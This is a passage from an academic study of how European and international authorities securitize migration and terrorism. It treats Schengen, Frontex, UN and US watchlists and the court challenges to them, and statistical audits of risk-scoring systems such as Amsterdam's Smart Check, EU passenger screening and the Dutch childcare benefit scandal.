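France's detention policy developed alongside a much larger change in European borders. The Schengen agreements came into force in 1995. They lifted checks at the borders between member countries and strengthened them at the outer border (Bigo, 2009, *Immigration controls and free movement in Europe*). Governments presented the stronger outer checks as compensation for the lifted internal ones. They argued that if a smuggler could drive from Portugal to Germany without showing a passport, officials had to stop him before he reached Portugal.

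Huysmans objects to this reasoning because it assumes, without saying so, that passport checks at internal borders had been protecting people from crime, and that removing them left a security gap that controls on foreigners could fill. Once officials accepted this, asylum and immigration measures belonged in the same package as those on drugs and organised crime. No one had to announce that asylum seekers threatened Europe's survival, because the controls looked like a technical consequence of free movement.

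The Schengen Information System put this package into practice. It is a shared database that police, border guards and immigration officials can search. According to Boswell, in 2003 it held over a million records on people and 14 million on objects. The great majority of the records on people were instructions to refuse entry to a foreigner from outside the European Union. The same instruction was used for convicted or suspected criminals, rejected asylum seekers and people who had broken immigration rules.

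This is good evidence that a routine can treat migrants and criminals alike without a speech that equates them, but weaker evidence about whether the routines came before the speeches. Governments negotiated Schengen openly as a treaty, and some were making alarmed speeches about migration in the same years, as French interior ministers did in the early 1990s while Schengen was still in preparation. Huysmans's point is mainly that governments justified their actions by technical necessity instead of emergency. A technical argument gives opponents a less obvious claim to reject.

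### After September 2001

Boswell checked political debates and press coverage in several European countries after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and found surprisingly few claims that migrants were dangerous. The attacks had given governments a strong reason to make such claims, and many scholars assumed that they had done so. A few politicians did link migrants to terrorism at first, such as the German interior minister Otto Schily, who said that asylum seekers suspected of terrorism should face immediate deportation. But from late 2001, terrorism almost disappeared from European debates about irregular migration.

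Spain is her most striking example. Most of the suspects in the Madrid train bombings of March 2004 were Moroccan, and an estimated 200,000 Moroccans were living in Spain without papers. The attacks could have given the government a strong pretext for tightening migration control, but days later the new prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, announced that migration policy would focus less on security and more on the labour market. In 2005 Spain gave legal status to more than 700,000 irregular migrants, and Moroccans were the largest group among them.

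Boswell argues that the attempt to link migration to terrorism failed because governments wanted foreign workers and because the link didn't fit the facts. In Britain, a 2001 law let the government detain or deport foreigners it suspected of terrorism. Two years later, a review committee reported that nearly half of the people the authorities suspected of terrorism were British nationals, whom Britain could not deport. The committee added that deporting the others might only move the danger abroad. In the Copenhagen School's terms, this was a securitizing move that failed, partly because Parliament could check it against evidence.

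Meanwhile, officials were linking migration and counter-terrorism through databases. Nine days after the September 2001 attacks on the United States, European interior and justice ministers discussed whether to open the Schengen database to other public services for counter-terrorism. They also planned a Visa Information System, a database of visa applications and decisions. A draft law of January 2005 would have given access only to asylum, immigration and visa authorities. In March the ministers decided that the system should also be available for counter-terrorism, and after the London bombings that July they asked for faster action. They did keep some limits on access. In April 2005, for example, they let the EU's police and judicial agencies use the Schengen database, but did not let them use its immigration data for criminal investigations.

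Boswell emphasises that counter-terrorism agencies took over databases that officials had built to control migration. Paris scholars had expected the reverse, with migration officials taking over methods from counter-terrorism. The security services could now search for people who had applied for visas, although no leading politician had won an argument that visa applicants were dangerous. Boswell concludes that agencies can adopt security practices without waiting for a "green light" from political debate. Her findings are some of the best evidence for the Paris account, even though she presents her article mainly as a criticism of it.

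However, the evidence does not show a routine free of declarations. Ministers made the decisions in response to attacks that political leaders had called an emergency, though no one had declared the people in the databases a threat. As on Bigo's continuum, a measure aimed at terrorists affected other people.

Boswell also challenges Bigo's assumption that agencies seek more power. An immigration ministry has to deport people, admit workers and keep good relations between ethnic groups, and it can't fully succeed at all three. Better data might only make its failures easier to see. The former home secretary David Blunkett described the Home Office as "an absorber of punishments", and it seems unlikely that such an organisation would be eager to announce new dangers it would then have to remove. Boswell suggests that resistance inside a ministry could even make politicians more cautious about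 declaring a threat, which would mean that administrative routine can prevent declarations as well as precede them.

Her evidence, which ends in 2005, shows that one declaration, which linked irregular migrants to terrorism, mostly failed. This finding is narrower than the article's subtitle, *Explaining the Absence of Securitization*, might suggest. She accepts that European politicians had already treated migration as a security matter when they talked about "hordes" at the southern coasts or trafficking gangs.

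### Frontex

The starting point is clearer for Frontex, the European Union's border agency, because the EU created it by a regulation of 26 October 2004. Léonard and Kaunert list its six original tasks in *The Securitization of Migration in the European Union*: coordinating joint operations, training border guards, analysing risks, following research, providing extra help to member states, and organising joint deportations. Most of these are ordinary administrative work, and none depends on a state of emergency.

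Andrew Neal (2009) studied the origins of Frontex. Léonard and Kaunert group him with Boswell as notable exceptions to the view of most scholars that Europe has successfully securitized migration. The timing gives some support to both sides. Boswell reports that when European ministers met after the Madrid bombings in March 2004, they cited a plan for a border agency as relevant to counter-terrorism. The plan therefore existed before that meeting, and the bombings gave ministers another reason to support it. The attacks of 2001 may have helped it earlier. Chillaud, in *Frontex as the Institutional Reification of the Link between Security, Migration and Border Management*, looks further back, calling the criminalisation of illegal immigration the "original sin" of the European Union in this field.

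Frontex's first large operations began in 2006, when thousands of people were leaving West Africa by boat for the Canary Islands. The EU commissioner Franco Frattini described the Hera II operation as humanitarian because it would save lives at sea. Portugal sent a corvette (a small warship), and Italy and Finland sent aircraft. The agency later announced that the patrols had stopped more than 3,500 migrants close to the African coast. A researcher who studied only the speeches would find a rescue mission and miss the equipment, which suggested something closer to a naval blockade.

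Léonard and Kaunert argue that the equipment used to control migration can itself make migration look like a threat. They count a practice as securitizing if authorities normally use it against accepted security problems, as when they send troops or tanks, or if it involves cooperation with military or police bodies. These criteria help identify security routines, but they partly depend on earlier declarations. People see a warship as a sign of danger because they already associate it with war, and the first criterion refers to issues that somebody had "previously successfully securitized".

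Frontex's risk analyses are a less visible part of its work but may matter more. They inform EU decisions about budgets, operations and strategy. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) argues that these reports look like technical overviews but contain security assumptions, obscuring the people who are moving and treating the border almost as a person who could be harmed. If that is right, a report can give readers the idea of a threat without declaring one.

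Bigo's article *The (in)securitization practices of the three universes of EU border control* (2014) draws on observation of navies, border police and database analysts, who do different kinds of border work. (In)securitization is his term for practices that are presented as providing security and thereby spread a sense of insecurity. Naval officers think of border control in terms of deterrence and force. Border guards question and detain people, while analysts track populations on the move and sort trusted travellers from untrusted ones. Bigo concludes that these work routines explain what happens at borders better than the professionals' justifications do.

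This complicates his earlier picture of professionals who share a sense of what a suspicious person looks like. It also makes it harder to say which came first, because "the routine" may be three routines with different histories. A navy can react to a minister's speech by sending a ship within weeks. An analyst's database takes years to build and may still be used to sort travellers long after the ship has returned.

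### Declarations that open a path, and routines that come first

In the first of two possible sequences Bourbeau describes, a declaration sets a course and routines then entrench it. He borrows the term *critical juncture* from political science for a moment of choice that puts a country on a course it can't easily leave. Officials then carry their habits into each new situation, which makes the course harder to change. The *East Sea* case fits this sequence well.

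In the second sequence, officials act first, away from public attention, and politicians justify the practice later. The clearest example in Bourbeau's material is the Quilès law, in which parliament gave a legal basis to detention that already existed. Similarly, the Home Office appealed to national danger to defend its fines on lorry drivers.

Speeches and routines can each come first at different times in the same country. In July 2010, after riots in Grenoble, President Nicolas Sarkozy blamed fifty years of poorly regulated immigration and announced a war on traffickers and criminals. France had by then been detaining tens of thousands of migrants a year for a decade, though Bourbeau treats the speech as a new turning point. The ratio of detainees to accepted immigrants rose from nearly 25 percent in 2009 to nearly 30 percent in 2011, but it had been rising before the speech too.

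Declarations can also have little effect at the border. Bigo notes that French immigration ministers promised to send home all illegal migrants and prevent new arrivals, while Frontex counted 175,000 illegal crossings into the EU in 2008, a fifth more than the year before. Checks were strict at airports, where checking is easy, and absent along thousands of kilometres of coast and land border. Bigo still thinks the promises did harm, because the rush to deport people led to arbitrary treatment of individuals.

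Bourbeau rejects the question "Which logic comes first?" and prefers to ask how declarations and routines reinforce each other. This is sensible for a case as long and complicated as France's, but the order still matters for prediction. If routines of exclusion nearly always grow out of a declared threat, people who worry about exclusion by AI filters can watch for the declaration and oppose it. If routines often come first, people who watch for declarations will miss many cases until the filters are already in use.

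The case studies show that either speeches or routines can come first, and that a routine can outlast the speeches that accompanied it. They can't be used to estimate how often each order occurs, because scholars didn't choose the cases at random. Bourbeau picked France partly because its passionate debates had left plenty of sources, so declarations could be expected there. Researchers studying Frontex picked an agency that rarely makes speeches, so they were likely to find routines. The cases also overlap, since France belongs to Schengen and takes part in Frontex operations, and they come from one continent and roughly twenty years.

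Surveys can cover more people. Lahav and colleagues, writing in *Migration Studies*, used surveys of members of the European Parliament from 1993 and 2004 to look for a change in attitudes after September 2001. But politicians' attitudes bear on the speeches rather than the routines, and a survey of them can't show when a database administrator began refusing people. To estimate how often each came first, researchers would need to list exclusionary practices before knowing how any of them began, then find the first declaration and the first routine use for each. They would also have to include practices that never attracted a speech, a court case or a scholar's attention, which are the hardest to find.

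## Court records: how watchlists exclude and how they are challenged

Officials rarely tell outsiders how they put a name on a watchlist, but they may have to tell a judge if a listed person sues. Court records therefore contain some of the dates and reasons that are hard to find for migration control. Some of the best-documented challenges concern two lists. The United Nations list of people and groups linked to al-Qaida and Islamic State freezes their money and stops them travelling abroad. The US No Fly List bars people from aircraft flying to, from or over the United States.

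### How a name gets onto a list

The UN list began with Resolution 1267, which the Security Council adopted in October 1999 against the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan. The Council later stopped requiring a connection with Afghanistan and targeted people wherever they lived. Michaelsen (2010), in *The Security Council's Al Qaeda and Taliban Sanctions Regime*, calls this a system of "executive proscription" because governments, not courts, decide who belongs on the list.

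A government proposes a name to the 1267 Committee, on which all fifteen members of the Security Council sit, and the Committee adds it to its sanctions list if no member objects. The proposal often relies on classified intelligence. A person can be listed without a criminal conviction and has no chance to reply before the restrictions begin.

Amin Muhammad Ul Haq Saam Khan has one of the oldest entries, number QDi.002. The Committee listed him on 25 January 2001 for association with al-Qaida, Osama bin Laden or the Taliban, but the United Nations did not publish a summary of its reasons until 10 January 2011. His listing came before the attacks of September 2001, so this routine is older than the American "war on terror".

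Names pass through more hands in the United States. *The politics of security lists* (de Goede and Sullivan, 2016), which is based partly on leaked and declassified documents, describes a chain of three databases. Agencies such as the FBI and the CIA send names to a classified master database. Officials copy many of these names, without the secret material, into a screening database that police and border officers can use. The No Fly List is a smaller extract with stricter criteria. In 2014 the master database had more than 1.1 million entries, and the screening database had about 680,000. In 2006 the No Fly List and a list of passengers for extra questioning together held 119,000 names.

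To put someone on the No Fly List, officials need a "reasonable suspicion" that the person is knowingly involved in terrorism or related activity, which they may infer from the circumstances as a whole. According to guidance leaked to the press, "irrefutable evidence or concrete facts are not necessary". The material that counts against a person is called "derogatory information", a term from credit scoring, where it covers items such as bankruptcies and unpaid taxes.

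Officials can also rely on other lists. The American guidance defines "known terrorists" to include everyone on the UN list, even though the UN doesn't require a conviction. Repeated contact with a "known" terrorist can then justify adding someone else. When one agency copies another's list, it can end up treating a suspicion as an established fact.

Officials have more reason to add names than to leave them off. In 2009 a Nigerian man, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an aircraft flying to the United States. His father had warned an American embassy about him, and his name was in the master database, but officials had judged the information too thin for the No Fly List. After the failed attack, the number of American citizens on the list apparently almost doubled.

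The American office that runs the master database reported its millionth entry in 2013 as a testament to its staff's "hard work and dedication". The UN's monitoring experts also want more names. In a report to the UN Security Council (2026), they expressed concern that the UN's sanctions committee had added only one in 2025. The UN list had only 252 individuals and 89 entities at the end of that year. The committee added two people on 26 March 2026, one of whom appears in the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026), and a third on 30 March. A likely reason for the difference in size is that any of fifteen governments can block a UN listing, whereas an American agency doesn't need its rivals' consent. The procedure for adding names therefore seems to have a large effect on how much a watchlist grows.

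### How an entry spreads

A UN listing takes effect through thousands of people who have no say in it. The three national offices described here, for example, do not have to decide whether Khan is dangerous. Albania's financial intelligence agency, Agjencia e Inteligjencës Financiare, circulates Khan's entry, which also links to an Interpol notice. Guyana's revenue authority passed on the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026). Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) had already issued 412 orders giving effect to the list when it issued another applying the restrictions to everyone on the updated version.

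The Committee also found a way to make governments check the list at airports. *Global Listing Technologies and the Politics of Expertise*, a chapter of Sullivan's *The Law of the List* (2020), describes how the Committee worked with the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits airport security worldwide. The Committee got the organization to include the handling of data on listed people in its standards. A country that fails the audits could lose its place in international aviation, so even a government that cared little about the UN list had a strong commercial reason to apply it.

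Private companies spread watchlist entries further. World-Check sells banks a database that combines hundreds of official lists with names its own researchers find in court records, newspapers and blogs. It held 1.2 million records in 2009, and only about 10 to 20 percent come from formal security lists. The company told de Goede and Sullivan that a person the UN had removed from its list would still count as a "heightened risk" customer. Someone can therefore win removal from the original list and still have trouble opening a bank account.

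de Goede, Leander and Sullivan (2016), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue about lists, make a stronger claim. They argue that a list helps to create the category it seems only to record. The British version of the UN list, for example, arranges people from separate conflicts in Egypt, Indonesia, Somalia and elsewhere in one alphabetical table. A bank clerk who consults it sees al-Qaida as a single worldwide organisation and sees nothing of the doubts behind each entry. The researchers think this is one reason why lists are hard to contest.

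There is good evidence that copying removes the doubts. It is harder to show that the format changed how governments understood al-Qaida, because they also had intelligence reports and bin Laden's own statements. The claim is more convincing when applied to the clerk, who has only the list.

### The Kadi judgments

The UN added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list in October 2001. The European Union copied the entry into its own law within days and froze his assets. It gave him neither reasons nor evidence. Kadi could not sue the Security Council, so he sued the EU.

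A lower European court dismissed Kadi's case in 2005 because it thought it had almost no power to review measures that the UN required. In September 2008 the EU Court of Justice overturned that decision. The judges held that European courts must check every EU regulation against fundamental rights, even one that implements a UN resolution. They found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to defend himself, to have a court review the decision, and to property. The Court did not decide whether he had financed terrorism, and it left his assets frozen for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

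The EU obtained a summary of reasons from the UN Committee, sent it to Kadi, invited his comments and listed him again that November. The summary made several allegations about his charity and his businesses, which he denied in detail. He sued again, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled for him a second time. The court required the authorities to show that at least one of their reasons had a sufficiently solid factual basis. They could ask to keep some evidence secret, but the judges would decide whether secrecy was justified and how much weight the material deserved. The authorities had produced no evidence for the allegations against Kadi.

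The 2008 judgment required officials to give reasons, and the 2013 judgment added that they must have evidence for them. Requiring reasons changes little if nobody checks whether they are true. The second victory made little practical difference to Kadi, because the UN Committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012, after his property had been frozen for more than ten years.

The litigation changed the UN's procedures even though no European court has authority over the UN. According to de Goede and Sullivan, the Committee began in 2009 to publish a "narrative summary" of the reasons for each listing, as a direct response to the European cases. Sullivan argues that the judgments damaged the list's credibility, which the UN needed because it relies on governments to enforce the list.

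De Goede and Sullivan also think these reforms strengthened the list, since officials could still act against people before any crime and now had a more respectable procedure for doing so. *Transnational legal assemblages and global security law* makes a similar argument about proposals to let EU courts handle secret intelligence. I think this is a fair description of what happened, but a weak argument against suing. Kadi was better off for being given reasons, and people listed after him could use a review procedure that he had lacked for most of his case.

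### The Ombudsperson

In December 2009, the Security Council established an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) describes how the process worked for Yassine Chekkouri. The Ombudsperson sent his request to the Committee on 23 June 2023, and governments then had six months to submit information. Over the next four months, the Ombudsperson questioned Chekkouri's side and wrote a report, which went to the Committee in April 2024. The Ombudsperson presented the report in June, and the Committee removed Chekkouri on 23 August. He received formal notice two weeks later, more than fourteen months after the case began.

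The Committee still makes the final decision, but since 2011 the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless all fifteen members agree to reject it or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council. This reverses the rule for adding names, under which a single objection can keep a person off the list.

By March 2025 the Committee had decided 105 cases through this procedure. According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025), it granted 72 requests and refused 33, and 67 individuals and 28 entities left the list as a result. The Committee removed Hajjaj al-Ajmi of Kuwait in June 2025. The announcement, the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025), gives his birth date and six spellings of his name but no reason for his removal.

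The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough information to justify a listing now and does not review the original decision, so the 69 percent success rate doesn't show how many listings were mistakes. Some petitioners may once have belonged to al-Qaida and then left. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson explains that in other cases the information may never have been enough to show a link. The public figures combine both groups, and the detailed reports that would separate them are confidential.

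Since June 2024, petitioners have received a nearly complete copy of the Ombudsperson's report, with security-sensitive passages removed, whereas earlier petitioners got only a summary. They still receive it only after the decision. The Ombudsperson also states that listed people receive no due process when the Committee first lists them, so the procedure corrects some listings years later but does not prevent any.

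The office itself is weak. In the two cases it completed between March and September 2024, seven governments did not answer its requests for information. In another case, the Ombudsperson could not interview a petitioner on schedule because the UN was short of travel money. In a speech, Ombudsperson Richard Malanjum warned that the office's independence relied on informal arrangements that officials could easily dismantle (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2023). He submitted his resignation in March 2025, effective that October.

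The Committee also reviews entries itself. In February 2024 it added a sentence to each of 85 entries, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 85 Entries* (2024). The sentence gives the date a review ended, 30 October 2023, but does not tell the listed person what the reviewers considered. Khan's entry shows reviews in 2010 and 2019, and he stayed on the list after both.

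Politically important people can leave the list by a different route, because political leaders can take control of the routine when a name matters to them. Ahmad al-Sharaa, who once led an al-Qaida affiliate, became president of Syria after his forces helped overthrow Bashar al-Assad. The Committee approved all six requests to let him travel during the second half of 2025, and in November the Security Council removed him and another Syrian from the list by resolution, so he did not need the Ombudsperson.

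### Challenges to the No Fly List

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect who had studied at Stanford University, was the first person to win a challenge to the No Fly List. The government did not consider her a threat, and the trial showed that the FBI had listed her through human error. Correcting this took more than eight years of litigation, which ended in January 2014. She still could not return to the United States, because the State Department had revoked her visa based on another list, which included her because of the same mistake. The FBI could add names to that second list, but only the State Department could remove them.

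In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled in *Latif v. Holder* that the complaint procedure for the No Fly List violated due process. At the time, officials had instructions neither to confirm nor to deny that anyone was on a watchlist. The government changed the procedure the following year. American citizens and permanent residents who are refused boarding can now ask whether they are on the list, and may get an unclassified summary of the reasons. Other foreigners did not gain the same right.

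The US Supreme Court's opinion in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) summarises the allegations of Yonas Fikre, an American citizen who emigrated from Sudan. While he was in Sudan on business in 2009, two FBI agents at the US embassy told him he could not fly home because he was on the No Fly List. They questioned him about his mosque in Portland, Oregon, and offered to help get him off the list if he became an informant. He refused. He says authorities in the United Arab Emirates later detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He then went to Sweden, where he began his lawsuit and stayed until 2015.

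In May 2016 the government told Fikre that it had removed him from the list. It then asked the court to dismiss his case, arguing that there was nothing left to decide. It later promised not to list him again on the basis of "currently available information". It never explained why it had put him on the list or why it had taken him off.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in March 2024 that Fikre's lawsuit could continue. A defendant who stops a practice after being sued has to prove that the practice can't reasonably be expected to resume. The government's promise not to relist Fikre covered only his past conduct, so officials might relist him if he did the same things again. The ruling did not settle whether the listing was lawful or require the government to give him its reasons. The judges called their decision provisional because no court had yet tested his allegations.

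This ruling helps plaintiffs because the government can't reliably end a No Fly lawsuit just by taking them off the list. Before the ruling, the government could hope to avoid justifying a listing in court by delisting a plaintiff who persisted. That would have helped the plaintiff but kept the routine out of the public record.

If Fikre's account is true, the agents used the list partly to recruit him. Sullivan reports a similar practice at the UN, where the Committee sometimes listed people on the edges of terrorist activity to encourage them to inform on more important figures. Officials may therefore list people based on how useful they think the pressure will be, as well as how dangerous they think the person is. Bigo's account of lists and suspicion doesn't fully capture this, because he assumes that officials list people to predict what they will do.

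### Who declared a threat, and who chose the people?

The UN list began with a public declaration. Resolution 1267 rests on Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council impose binding measures after finding a threat to peace. In 1999 the Council found such a threat in the Taliban's refusal to stop sheltering terrorists. Later resolutions extended this to al-Qaida and Islamic State. This fits the Copenhagen account well, since the Council's members were the "enabling audience" whose votes authorised the measures.

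But the declaration did not identify most of the people it now affects. The Committee chose them one at a time from names that governments proposed. A defender of the Copenhagen School could reply, with some justification, that every entry is a small declaration, because the Committee publishes the name under the heading of a threat to peace. Still, nobody has to persuade an audience outside the Committee that Khan in particular is dangerous. The UN list is a mixed case because the Committee gets its authority from a declaration but selects people through routine.

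The No Fly List is closer to pure administrative routine. American leaders publicly declared a war on terror, but officials choose the people on the list in secret, and no politician needs to mention them.

Researchers disagree about whether such lists suspend the ordinary rules. *Blacklisting and the ban* describes blacklisting in Europe as an exceptional measure and a kind of banishment. Sullivan's book emphasises the mundane, continuous office work involved, which doesn't look much like an emergency. In Kadi, the courts held that the ordinary rules had applied all along and the EU had broken them. American officials classify listing as prevention, not punishment, so the protections of criminal law don't apply and officials don't need to suspend them.

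Diplomats formally decide who goes on the UN list, although they depend on intelligence agencies and the monitoring experts. For the No Fly List, analysts in several agencies share the decision. De Goede and Sullivan argue that this makes listings hard to challenge through lawsuits, because courts look for one official who made one decision. The Ibrahim case only partly supports this argument. The court traced her listing to an FBI error, but winning against that decision did not remove the copies of her listing.

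The UN publishes the names on its list, and travellers learn about the No Fly List when an airline turns them away. This notice made every later safeguard possible, because people can demand reasons for a listing only if they know or at least suspect that it exists.

### The people who never sue

Courts hear only from people who learned that they were listed and had the means to challenge it. Kadi was wealthy, and Fikre and Ibrahim kept their cases going for years. In its first fifteen years, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson, created by the Security Council, accepted only 112 requests, and lawyers assisted in 64 of them. The office found that many listed people knew little about the procedure, and thinks this could be one reason the number is so low.

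We can't tell whether the court record makes watchlists look better or worse than they are. People with strong cases are probably more likely to sue, so mistakes may be more common among those who challenge a listing than among everyone listed. But some of the people with the strongest cases may be poor, in hiding, or unaware that they can complain. Governments may also remove the most embarrassing names before a judge sees the file. To estimate the rate of mistakes, someone independent would have to examine a random sample of all entries, challenged or not.

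Courts are even less likely to hear cases about exclusions by a pretraining filter, since a community whose writings it removed might have no date, document or decision to cite in a challenge.

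## Statistical audits: what risk scores do to the people they sort

A statistical audit can cover everyone a program has scored, including people who never knew they were scored, whereas a lawsuit usually exposes one person's case. The auditor obtains the program's decisions, checks as many as possible against what later turned out to be true, and counts the mistakes. The count can show that the program makes errors, or that its errors affect one group more often than another, but not that anyone wanted to exclude that group.

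### From past cases to a decision

Amsterdam's Smart Check is one of the few scoring programs that outsiders have been able to examine closely. The city began designing it in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city later gave several versions to journalists, who describe how it worked in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

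The builders started with 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients whose outcomes the city knew. They chose 15 features of each person, such as total assets, the number of addresses on file, and whether the person had applied for benefits before. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity if an ethnic group is concentrated in one district.

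Next, a learning program used the past outcomes to weight these features and produced a *model*, a formula for scoring new applicants. The city picked a type of model whose predictions staff could trace to individual features. An application that scored above the threshold would go to the investigations department, which could request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced.

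The past cases are the weakest part of this method. Suppose investigators had recorded a migrant's missing form as an error but overlooked a native speaker's. The model would learn this difference in treatment as if it were a difference in honesty. The model also learns nothing from people nobody investigated, so it can't discover a kind of fraud that investigators never looked for.

### Why most alarms are false

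In the earlier example of a million travellers, the system caught 90 of 100 real targets. A better system hardly improves the result. Suppose a test catches 99 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It finds 99 targets and raises 9,999 false alarms, so 99 of the 10,098 people flagged, or 0.98 percent, are targets.

This happens because targets are so rare among the people tested, which is called a low *base rate*. There are 9,999 harmless travellers for every target, so even a small error rate among them produces far more flags than there are targets to find. Catching all 100 targets would raise the share of flagged people who are targets to only 0.99 percent. To raise it much further, officials have to wrongly flag fewer people, which with the same program means raising the threshold and missing more targets.

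The table shows the trade-off for a hypothetical program. In this program, the scores of targets and of other travellers form two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one possible threshold gives the figures above.

| Share of harmless travellers flagged | Targets caught (of 100) | False alarms | Targets as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
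| 0.1% | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 82 | 100 | 45% |

Even at the strictest threshold, more than half of the flagged travellers are harmless, and 18 targets pass unflagged. The example is generous, because few programs could separate two groups so cleanly. The arithmetic doesn't determine which row officials should choose, but a missed attacker is much more likely than a wrongful stop to end an official's career.

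### Five in six

Under the EU's 2016 Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send booking data for every flight into or out of the EU to a national office. The office's computers compare the data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria". Verfassungsblog (2023), quoting the European Commission, describes these as search criteria drawn from past and current investigations. The criteria are meant to find people the police don't yet know.

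A staff review by the European Commission (2020) gives examples of criteria for screening passengers: a ticket from a travel agency that traffickers use, a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay. One passenger whose booking matched criteria that officials had written after catching other smugglers was carrying four kilograms of heroin. These criteria are more like a set of rules than a score, but officials derive them from past cases in a similar way.

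A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of the system. In its ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022, C-817/19) noted that human reviewers had rejected the automated match for at least five out of six of the people identified in 2018 and 2019. The Commission's percentages are close to this. In 2019 the computers flagged 0.59 percent of all passengers, and after review staff passed on 0.11 percent of all passengers to other authorities. Staff therefore dropped about 81 percent of matches that year, slightly less than five in six. In 2018 they dropped 84 percent.

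These figures show that the system makes errors, but they don't measure how well the profiling works. They combine matches on criteria with matches against databases, where a harmless passenger may share a name with a wanted person. Staff referred passengers who seemed to deserve a closer look, and not all of them were criminals. Since nobody reviewed the passengers whom the computers did not flag, the figures don't show how many targets the system missed.

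The judges upheld the system anyway. They accepted that it had already identified some dangerous passengers, and held that its suitability "essentially depends" on proper human review. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, from the campaign group EDRi, argues that the five-in-six figure should itself be ample evidence that the analysis is unsuitable. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, had also questioned the Commission's evidence, noting that it included few success stories for such a large amount of data.

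The board's objection is stronger than EDRi's. When targets are rare, a high proportion of false alarms is unavoidable, and whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to people before someone corrects the mistake. Here, officials study a passenger's booking but may not act against anyone on the computer's result alone. The high rejection rate also suggests that reviewers were not simply approving the computer's results. But a few success stories can't show that the system justifies collecting everybody's data, because the police might have caught some of those people by other means.

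The judges set two limits that bear on AI. They ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, partly because passengers might never learn why such a system had picked them and so couldn't challenge the result. They also read the law as banning neutrally worded criteria that put people at a particular disadvantage because of, for instance, their ethnic origin, religion or philosophical beliefs. The Commission's review had found that four member states had not correctly written the ban on discriminatory criteria into national law.

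A government may screen all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat, present or foreseeable, and only for a limited time. A court or an independent body must be able to review the decision. Without such a threat, the government has to restrict screening to selected routes, travel patterns or airports. The Court of Justice of the European Union required no such finding for flights to and from the rest of the world, where screening is routine. People flying within the EU thus have a protection that resembles the Copenhagen School's sequence, since the government has to assert a threat and a reviewer can reject the claim.

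The Commission cited past emergencies even to justify that routine. Its 2011 proposal for the law referred to the attacks of September 2001 and two failed plots against aircraft, including the 2009 attempt that had also led American officials to expand the No Fly List.

### ETIAS, a system without results

The EU plans to extend this kind of screening to people who don't need a visa. Its European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require them to fill in an online form and pay €20 before visiting any of 30 European countries. According to the *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026), computers will check each application against EU databases that include visa records, Schengen alerts, border crossings and the criminal records of non-EU citizens.

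The regulation that created ETIAS in 2018 adds *screening rules* for applicants who appear in none of these databases. The Commission first defines the risks, for example from statistics showing that some group of travellers overstays at an unusual rate. A central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, then turns them into indicators that combine details such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, level of education and occupation. A program compares every application with the indicators. If an application matches one, officials in a member state must assess the applicant individually and may not refuse them automatically because of the match.

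If young men from a certain city have often overstayed, a young man from that city who has never broken a rule would need an official to clear him because of what other people did. The regulation forbids indicators based on race, religion or political opinion, but expressly allows nationality. It also applies the same procedure to security, illegal immigration and epidemics, much like the continuum Bigo described.

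Nobody can yet audit the results of ETIAS because it has not launched. In February 2026 the information pack listed "ETIAS will start in 2027" among the media's mistakes and promised a start in the last quarter of 2026. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reports that by August the EU had postponed the launch indefinitely. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) attributes the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the new database of border crossings. In mid-October there was still no date, and *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026) described a launch in 2026 as unlikely.

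### Nationality as a risk factor

From 2013 the Dutch tax office scored applications for childcare benefit with a model that later became part of a national scandal. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax office hadn't needed this information to select risky applications, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory.

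Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center account. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

The model can't account for all this harm. It helped choose which files officials opened, but officials decided whom to accuse. The tax office also applied a rule that could make parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as leaving part of the childcare bill unpaid. That rule would still have ruined families if the model had been perfectly even-handed, though the mix of families would have been different.

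The harsh routine developed in public view, and political speeches mattered too. In 2013 Dutch broadcasters reported that a gang had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits fraudulently, and members of parliament demanded tougher checks. The members were complaining about stolen money, not a threat to the nation's survival, so their demands fall short of a declaration in the Copenhagen sense.

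The Netherlands also had System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined data from many government bodies to find people likely to commit benefit, tax or labour fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them, so the judges could not check how the model worked. The government also had no duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

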